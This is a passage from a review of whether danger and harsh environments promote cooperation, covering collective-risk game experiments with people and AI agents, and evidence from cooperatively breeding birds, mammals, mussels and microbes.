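Higher risk increased the success rate by at least 18 percentage points in every comparison. Practice can't explain this, because the effect appeared both when the risk rose and when it fell. This is the best evidence that people respond to the risk r as the theory assumes, although it covers only risks at which cooperation is already worthwhile.

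It is less clear whether cooperation continues after the danger falls. In 2018, contributions declined slowly after the risk fell, and Szekely and colleagues concluded that strong social norms had kept them up. In 2020, contributions fell at once to 45 points, below the 50 points contributed by players who had faced the lower risk from the start.

Vriens and colleagues had also expected the pandemic itself to make people more cooperative, but average contributions and overall success hardly changed between 2018 and 2020. This fits the models, in which players have a reason to contribute only if doing so can prevent a loss. Contributions were already close to 50 points, though, and anything more would have been wasteful. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025) likewise reports almost no difference in contributions when players also faced a background risk, meaning one they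 could not avoid through their own choices. Groups averaged slightly more than the target with or without it.

Part of the response to danger may come from what people expect of each other. Szekely and colleagues asked players how much they would contribute in various situations. On average, they chose 34 points if most of their group contributed less than 50 and saw nothing wrong with that, but 52 if most contributed at least 50 and thought everyone should. About a quarter of players instead said they would contribute less when others contributed more, as people might if they wanted to give only what the target required.

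Expectations were also more consistent and more accurate when the risk was higher. Szekely and colleagues take this as evidence that danger strengthens norms. But expectations are easier to get right when everyone behaves alike, so the study's measure of norm strength would tend to rise whenever contributions became more uniform, whatever the reason.

### Unequal endowments and pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, kept the risk at 50% and made some players poorer. They put 240 students into groups of six and let a computer make the first three rounds of payments. In equal groups it took €6 from each player's €40. In unequal groups it took €12 from three players, leaving them with €28, and nothing from the other three, who kept their €40. Half of the groups could also announce how much they intended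 to pay, after rounds 3 and 7, but these pledges were not binding.

Without pledges, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached €120. With pledges, seven equal and six unequal groups did. The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, perhaps because each player started with €6 already paid. From there, if everyone kept paying €2 per round, each player would end up with €20, against an expected €17 if everyone stopped.

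A poor player had less reason than a rich one to keep paying. Paying €2 in each remaining round would leave a poor player with €14, the same as they could expect if nobody paid any more. A rich player would keep €26 instead of an expected €20. The poor could therefore gain from success only if the rich paid more than an equal share of what was still needed. The rich did so in successful groups, and both types paid about €20 over the whole game.

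In failing groups, the rich chose to pay about €13 and the poor about €6, roughly half as much. The poor players' total was about €18 because the computer had also taken €12 of their money. Evolutionary models of inequality also have equilibria in which the rich contribute more readily than the poor. But people do not always follow this pattern, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) reports disproportionate contributions by the poor.

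In round 4, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early signals from the rich were decisive. However, larger payments also bring a group closer to its target directly, and the experiment did not assign rich players to be generous or mean.

The evidence for pledges is better because the researchers controlled who could make them. Thirteen of 20 groups succeeded with pledges, compared with seven of 20 without, although a gap this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), an experiment with groups of three, seven and eleven, found that even minimal communication could overcome inaction.

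### When nobody knows where the target lies

Players in these experiments knew exactly how much their group needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the exact target. They divided 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to buy chips for the group. Each student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member, regardless of who bought it. If the group missed its target, each member lost €15, partly out of a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips. Players exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges, then decided once how many chips to buy.

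| What players knew | Average number of chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Target 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Target 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Target between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Target between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the loss or the target was uncertain, every value within a range was equally likely. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the target was very harmful. All 20 groups with an uncertain target failed to reach it. Sixteen of them had no chance of reaching it, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of failing.

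The incentives explain the difference. Suppose a group with a known target of 150 chips is about to buy exactly that many, 15 per player. A player who buys none saves €6 but gives up €0.75 in chip payments and loses €15 because the group misses the target. If the target may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, buying one chip fewer raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have paid, so the chip isn't worth its €1 price to the player. It would be worth €2 to the group as a whole, and all ten players would be better off if they bought 200 chips.

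An uncertain target therefore makes the risk decline in a straight line instead of dropping suddenly. In Hagel and colleagues' theory, a straight-line decline also gave players much weaker incentives. When only the loss is uncertain, the risk still drops suddenly and the average loss is still €15.

How much uncertainty cooperation can survive follows from the same calculation. If the target lies somewhere in a range of R chips, one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That exceeds its price of €1 only if R is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of this line, with 100 students in each condition:

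| Possible targets | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 condition, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss. The figures for the known target and the widest range match those from 2012, probably because they come from the same groups, so only the three rows between them add new evidence.

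When the danger is greater, cooperation should be stable under more uncertainty. If the loss doubled to €30, the limit would double to about 31.6 chips, and cooperation could be stable in all but the widest range, which would require a loss of at least €95. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15, so they didn't test this prediction. Many players bought their ten cheap chips even in the bottom three rows, where self-interested players should have bought nothing, so the results don't imply that people give up completely when the target is uncertain.

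### Repeated damage and surprises

Danger can also increase when players risk losing money more than once. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* (Milinski and Innocenti, 2026) again used the ten-round game with £40 per player, a target of £120 and a 90% risk at the end. Thirty groups played this version. In another 30, each player lost £1 after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 if the group was behind schedule. In the last 30, these losses grew from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Staying on schedule to avoid them cost nothing extra, because the payments also counted towards the final target.

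Groups facing these losses paid more just before the losses were due and less afterwards, but they reached the final target about as often as the other groups. Only nine of the 30 groups with small losses and 12 of the 30 with growing losses stayed on schedule throughout. The largest losses also shrank players' endowments, leaving some with too little to pay. The four groups that lost £24 or more per player along the way all missed the final target.

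Milinski and Innocenti blame free riders, whom they call extortioners, for the lack of improvement. About 35% of players paid less than £20, and the others often made up the difference. Players' first payments predicted their totals, which suggests many had settled on a strategy before they had seen any damage. But extortioners are linked to failure partly by definition. If all six players pay at least £20, the group reaches its £120 target, so every failing group must contain at least one player who paid less.

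Port of Mars, an online game about a settlement on Mars, adds dangers that players can't foresee. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, analysed games played by groups of five students. The settlement starts with 100 points of "System Health" and loses 25 each round. Each player normally has ten blocks of time per round, and can use each block to restore one point of health or to pursue personal goals. Random events such as dust storms cause further damage, and they become more frequent as health declines. Everyone loses if health reaches zero. If the settlement survives, the player with the most personal points wins.

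Only 15 of 41 groups survived. Janssen and colleagues compared 11 surviving groups with 22 that failed, leaving out games in which a computer had replaced an absent player. Members of surviving groups had somewhat more prosocial values and exchanged about 10% more messages, but were no more averse to risk.

All of these groups played under the same rules, so comparing them can't show whether more dangerous rules would produce more cooperation. The random events give a better idea of how players reacted to danger. An event that destroyed ten points led each player to invest about 0.7 blocks more, so five players repaired roughly a third of the damage. Investment was highest when System Health was around 50 and lower when it was close to zero. Players may have given up by then, although groups that invest little are also most likely to reach that point.

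### From choices in a game to selection

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave Milinski's game to AI agents, using five language models from different companies. Groups of six copies of the same model played at 11 levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. Four of the models contributed about €20 each, in the original currency, at every positive risk, although the best result for the group was to pay nothing below 50%. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, three of these four paid much less at zero risk, but only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then paid little at a risk of 10% and a full share at 90%. Several models could correctly identify which choice paid better, but this barely affected how they played. A group that cooperates under great danger may therefore be following a habit unrelated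 to the danger. The researchers also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. The smallest contributors did best in a population of six, but in a population of 30, a model that paid exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk.

Human experiments mostly leave out selection, the process by which strategies that earn more become more common. Contributions change in the laboratory because the same kinds of people adjust to the risk. People could adjust in this way without having evolved under high risk, and selection could make a population more cooperative even if none of its members adjusted.

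Real players also behaved differently from simulated ones. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, players ended up contributing nothing when the risk was 10% and usually met the target when the risk was high. Milinski's students contributed even at 10%, and only half of their groups met the target at 90%. The students played once, so they couldn't learn from earlier games, and they probably brought habits from ordinary life, where people meet again and have reputations to protect.

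Free riders often do well in these experiments, as they do in the models. The winners in Port of Mars, for example, were less prosocial than the others in their groups. Whether free riding would spread depends on how much free riders lose when their group fails and on whether people copy members of their own group or of more successful groups. Researchers can observe the payoffs in a single game, but not whom people would copy.

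The stakes are also lower in these experiments than in the wild, where an animal that loses its winter food may die. A student who loses €40 that the experimenter just provided goes home no poorer than before. This matters most for results about the survival cost, q, because no participant has to earn a minimum to stay in the next generation.

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies, 92 of which used only students. It cites two studies in which people's cooperation in a game poorly predicted whether they would donate to reduce carbon emissions. It also describes a few experiments that showed new players what earlier ones had done. Researchers could extend this design to test selection by replacing the players after every game with newcomers who had seen their predecessors' choices and earnings. The risk would be 10%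 in some chains of players and 90% in others. If newcomers copied strategies in proportion to their success, the replicator dynamics would describe the result.

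## Whether harsh habitats produce cooperation in nature

Much of the evidence from nature concerns cooperative breeding, in which more than two individuals care for the same young. In birds, the extra carers, or helpers, are usually grown offspring that stay with their parents and feed younger siblings. Shen and Rubenstein (2025), in *Climate, cooperation and social evolution*, describe the paradox that cooperative breeders are associated with both variable and stable climates. Cooperatively breeding starlings tend to live where rainfall varies a lot, while hornbills that breed cooperatively live mostly in stable climates. Cooperatively breeding cichlid fishes are also more common in stable places than other cichlids are.

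### Sharing a territory or sharing the work

Shen and Rubenstein resolve the paradox by separating two benefits of living in a group. The first is resource defence, where a group may hold a good territory that its members can feed in, shelter in and perhaps inherit. Their work doesn't increase what the territory provides, so each newcomer leaves less for the others. The second is collective action, where members produce a benefit by working together, for example by feeding the young or driving off predators, so a newcomer can leave everyone better off.

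Resource defence matters most in stable habitats, which fill up until young animals can't find a good territory of their own. Seychelles warblers began to help only once their population was too large for every bird to have a territory. In harsh or unpredictable habitats, where a pair alone may fail to raise any young, collective action matters most.

The two benefits should also produce different kinds of groups. Suppose a breeder raises 1 young alone. With values that Shen and Rubenstein use, admitting a newcomer to a resource-defence group cuts this to 0.9, while the newcomer raises 0.4. The breeder should therefore turn away a stranger. If the newcomer is the breeder's own offspring, its young count for half as much as the breeder's own, so admitting it is worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. That is better than refusing only if the offspring has less than a 20% chance of finding a territory and raising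 1 young there. The offspring should prefer to stay if its chance is below 35%, so the two disagree when the chance is between 20% and 35%. In a collective-action group, a newcomer raises the breeder's own output to 1.5, so the breeder should admit even a stranger.

A theory that allows cooperation in both harsh and mild habitats is hard to refute by looking at where cooperators live. Experiments can test it, because the two benefits lead to opposite predictions. If young stay for the group's territory, improving it should lead more of them to stay, but if they stay for the benefit of working together, easing the conditions that make help necessary should lead fewer to stay. Shen and Rubenstein list an experiment on carrion crows as a test of the first prediction and one on sociable weavers as a test of the second. They add that measuring the relative importance of the two benefits requires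 both kinds of experiment in the same species.

### Helpers first or harsh climate first

In 2011 Walter Jetz and Dustin Rubenstein linked cooperative breeding in birds to natural variation in climate. They argued that species living in families may be better protected against unpredictable conditions (R&D World, *Researchers show environmental changes may affect vital cooperate bird behaviors*, 2011). The link may mean that harsh climates favour cooperative breeding, as biologists usually assumed, or that cooperative breeding came first and let species move into harsh climates.

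Cornwallis, Botero and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation facilitates the colonization of harsh environments*, tried to establish whether birds evolved cooperation before or after moving into harsh climates. They used the family tree of living birds to estimate how ancestral species bred and what climates they lived in. If harshness produces cooperation, helping should have arisen more often in lineages that already lived in harsh climates. If cooperation helps birds colonize harsh habitats, lineages that already had helpers should have moved into them more often.

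The researchers classified 4,707 species and counted 154 as cooperative because at least 10% of their nests had a non-breeding helper. They also needed data on climate and mating, which they had for 45 cooperative species and 263 others. "Harsh" meant a high score on an index that combined high temperatures, little variation in temperature between years and a lot of variation in rainfall. The 30% of species with the highest scores counted as living in harsh climates. These are the estimated rates of change:

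| Evolutionary change | Starting point | Estimated rate | Models in which the change never occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helpers to helpers | Mild climate | 0.02 | 1.1% |
| No helpers to helpers | Harsh climate | 0.01 | 44.7% |
| Mild climate to harsh climate | No helpers | 0.02 | 1% |
| Mild climate to harsh climate | Helpers | 0.05 | 2.7% |

Helping was no more likely to arise in harsh climates, but species with helpers moved into harsh climates about twice as readily as species without helpers. The ancestors of cooperative species had also lived in similar climates to the ancestors of other species. This pattern fits Zhang and Hui's model, in which cooperators could settle habitats too harsh for defectors.

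Monogamy came before helping. In the ancestors of cooperative species, an estimated 4% of broods had a father from outside the group, compared with 20% in the ancestors of other species. If a female mates with only one male, her grown offspring are as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own young. If every brood has a different father, they are half as closely related to their younger siblings, so helping must produce twice as many siblings to be worth as much as breeding. Kristensen and colleagues' hunting model is also consistent with cooperation starting among close relatives and later spreading to harsher habitats.

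The evidence is thinner than one would expect from the figure of 4,707 species. Only 21 of the 45 cooperative species in the model above lived in harsh climates, and the estimates of ancestral climates had wide margins of error. Cornwallis and colleagues report that 28% of species in harsh climates were cooperative, compared with 7% in mild ones, a fourfold difference. But the species counts they give for the model work out to 23% and 11%, only a twofold difference.

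One result even pointed the other way. According to the model, helping arose only in harsh climates among species whose females often mated with several males. Cornwallis and colleagues give this result little weight because the ancestors of cooperative breeders did not tend to mate with more males in harsher climates.

Not all animals follow the order that birds appear to. West, Dewar and colleagues note in *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of cooperation* that Australian rodents were more likely to start living in groups where rainfall was low and temperatures varied a lot. In mammals generally, the order is unknown. *Climate and the distribution of cooperative breeding in mammals* compares 32 cooperative species with 1,351 others and finds that monogamy and low rainfall predict cooperative breeding, but unpredictable rainfall, another kind of harshness, does not.

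### Families, strangers and habitats that got worse

Young birds can stay with their parents without helping at the nest. Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues argue in *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience* (2017) that earlier comparisons confused staying with helping. In 31% of the 3,005 bird species they sampled, offspring stayed with their parents after they could feed themselves but did not help to raise later broods. In another 13%, they also helped. Species rarely evolved directly from living without families to helping. The estimated rate of that transition was 0.002, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for the separate steps of forming families and then starting to help.

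Species that lived in families tended to live in places with longer growing seasons and more rain than species that did not, although the rain varied more between years. Among the family-living species, those with helpers lived where plant growth varied more within the year. Griesser and colleagues conclude that families formed in productive places and that helping evolved where families faced more variable conditions.

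The first conclusion weakens the idea that hardship brings animals together. The second gives hardship a role, but it is based on the climates where species live now, so it can't rule out that species had helpers before they moved there. Griesser and colleagues also mention that many regions with a lot of cooperative breeders have become less productive over time. Species with helpers may have survived there as conditions worsened and others died out, rather than colonising regions that were already harsh.

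The two research teams also used different criteria for cooperation. Griesser and colleagues classified 13% of their species as cooperative, while Cornwallis and colleagues, who required helpers at a tenth of nests, classified only 3%.

Climate may affect cooperation differently in birds that breed with unrelated adults than in birds that breed with family. In *Cooperation with nonfamily as a strategy for reproducing in variable climates*, Hansen Wheat, O'Connor and colleagues compared 39 species that breed in groups of unrelated adults, 128 that breed in family groups and 456 that breed in pairs. Among species that breed in unrelated groups, cooperation was more frequent in hot places where rainfall varied more between years. Among family breeders, it was more frequent in hot places with stable temperatures, and variation in rainfall made no clear difference.

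The evidence on birds seems contradictory partly because Cornwallis and colleagues' index counts heat, steady temperatures and erratic rainfall together as harshness. Hansen Wheat and colleagues found that families with helpers are associated with heat and steady temperatures but not with erratic rainfall, and a hot place with steady temperatures is not obviously harsh.

West and colleagues suggest that cause and effect may run in opposite directions in unrelated groups and family groups. Unrelated adults can join forces quickly when conditions deteriorate, so their cooperation may be a response to hardship. Family groups take longer to form and depend on monogamy, so they may be more likely to evolve in milder habitats and then allow species to move into harsh ones. The results for unrelated groups fit this idea, but they are correlations and don't show which came first.

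### Whether help is worth more in hard times

Both explanations require helpers to make a bigger difference when conditions are bad, as they do in pied kingfishers. The birds' main prey is harder to catch and less nutritious at Lake Victoria than at Lake Naivasha, and Shen and Rubenstein report that helpers improve breeding success more at Lake Victoria. In white-browed sparrow-weavers in the Kalahari, helpers protected the growth of the young when rainfall was low, according to *Cooperative care slows offspring telomere attrition and buffers growth against variable rainfall*.

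Helpers may be less able to make up for heat than for scarce food. *Helpers don't help when it's hot in a cooperatively breeding bird* reports that the benefit of having helpers disappeared at high temperatures in southern pied babblers. A helper can search for more food when it is scarce, but not if the weather is too hot for the helper as well.

Individuals can also become more cooperative when conditions get worse. Superb fairy-wrens respond to the distress calls of others with a risky display, and *Social restructuring during harsh environmental conditions promotes cooperative behaviour in a songbird* reports that such cooperation peaked in winter. The birds also change their social groups in winter and defend their territories less, so cold and food shortage may not be the only reasons for the peak. Szekely and colleagues' players adjusted their behaviour when the risk rose, and birds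 can likewise adjust theirs in winter without having evolved in a harsh climate.

Andras and colleagues list further cases of cooperation under adversity, including nematode worms that crowd together under stress and mole-rats that stay at home longer in dry regions. These cases are weaker evidence, since animals can do either without giving anything up for each other. In the desert ant *Veromessor pergandei*, several queens may found a nest together. *Desiccation limits recruitment in the pleometrotic desert seed‐harvester ant Veromessor pergandei* treats this as support for the view that joint founding evolved to colonise harsh habitats, but the behaviour's presence in a desert doesn't show whether it began there.

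West and colleagues describe an experiment in which larger, cooperative groups of the burying beetle *Nicrophorus nepalensis* bred across a wider range of temperatures and elevations than smaller, non-cooperative groups. The larger groups were better at competing with flies, which are more common where it is warm. But at intermediate elevations, where the beetles competed mainly with their own species, pairs did better than groups. Cooperation was favoured by the presence of a rival that the beetles could fight together, as the common-enemy hypothesis assumes.

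### Mussels under stress

Mussels protect each other from waves and predators by attaching sticky threads to their neighbours. The threads take a lot of energy to make, but each one protects both mussels. Larvae mix in the sea before they settle, so neighbours are no more closely related than mussels from distant parts of the same bed. Mussel beds are therefore useful for testing whether stress favours cooperation in the absence of kinship.

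In an evolutionary model of such beds, a mussel with no attachments has a 1% chance of surviving. Its chance rises along an S-shaped curve as it attaches to more neighbours. In a harsher environment, a mussel needs more attachments for an even chance of survival. If it needs two, a mussel attached to eight neighbours is almost certain to survive. With the same eight attachments, its chance is 82% if it needs six and 29% if it needs ten.

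Greater stress changed the density at which mussels made the most threads, rather than simply increasing the number they made. In mild conditions, mussels made the most threads when they had few neighbours within reach, because a few attachments were enough and, with more neighbours, each mussel could rely on the others' threads. In harsh conditions, they made the most threads in denser clumps.

When conditions varied strongly and unpredictably from one generation to the next, cooperation suffered, and mussels evolved to make very few threads at any density. Andras and colleagues found the opposite in their simulation, but there luck differed between individuals, so neighbours could insure each other. Mussels can't do this in a stormy generation, which is bad for all of them at once. The mussel model also leaves out food, which is often more plentiful at exposed sites, so it may exaggerate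 how much worse off mussels are there.

### Microbes that share what they make

Many microbes feed by releasing substances into their surroundings. Yeast releases the enzyme invertase, which breaks down sucrose outside the cell, and some bacteria release molecules that collect iron. Cells that don't make these substances can still benefit from them, and biologists call such cells cheats.

Scarcity could favour or hinder cooperation. A cell short of iron gains more from iron-collecting molecules, but a cell short of energy is less able to make them. The collective-risk dilemma with a fixed contribution involves a similar conflict, because danger gives players more reason to contribute while poverty makes them less able to. Which nutrient is scarce may therefore matter more than how scarce nutrients are overall.

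Comparisons between bacterial species suggest that cooperation lets them live in a wider range of environments. West and colleagues report that species found in more environments have more genes for proteins that work outside the cell, which neighbours can probably share. Species with a lower proportion of genes for cooperation were also more likely to become restricted to fewer environments later, which is some evidence about which change came first. However, a species that lives in many environments doesn't necessarily live in harsh ones.

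*The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports an experiment that goes against the spatial models in which cooperators escape from defectors into empty territory. The bacteria moved across a surface by swarming, which requires cooperation. Cheats invaded when the bacteria repeatedly expanded over solid material, but not when they lived in well-mixed liquid. The experiment varied where the bacteria grew, not how much food they had, so it is evidence against the idea that expansion generally favours cooperation but provides little evidence about scarcity.

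Cheats can also make a group less able to exploit a difficult environment, such as the body of a host. In one experiment that West and colleagues cite, no mice infected with only cooperative *P. aeruginosa* survived for three days, but half of the mice infected with both cooperators and cheats did.

### Few fixed targets in nature

These cases differ from the collective-risk dilemma in how they are harsh and in whether a group needs a particular number of contributors. The closest matches are approximate, because climate can change several quantities at once:

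| Case | What makes conditions harsher | Closest quantity in the games | Is there a group target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in variable climates | More years in which a brood may fail | Risk r | No known minimum number of helpers |
| Mammals in dry regions, sparrow-weavers in drought | Less food | Endowment b | No known minimum |
| Pied kingfishers | More effort needed to feed a brood | Survival cost q | No known minimum |
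| Fairy-wrens in winter | More food needed to stay alive | Survival cost q | No |
| Burying beetles | More competition from flies | Risk r, perhaps also target M | Possibly, if a group must reach a certain size to keep flies away |
| Mussels in the model | More attachments needed to survive | Target M | Only a gradual one, and separate for each mussel |
| Swarming bacteria | Nothing; only the growing surface changes | None of the four | No fixed number |

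The lack of a sharp target makes it easier for cooperation to start. A single helper at a nest can keep one more chick alive by bringing food, whereas a lone contributor achieves nothing in a group that needs several. If that chick is the helper's sibling and more chicks starve in dry years, a harsh climate can favour even the first helper. The birds' family tree suggests that most cooperative breeding did not begin this way, but this cannot be because a lone helper is useless.
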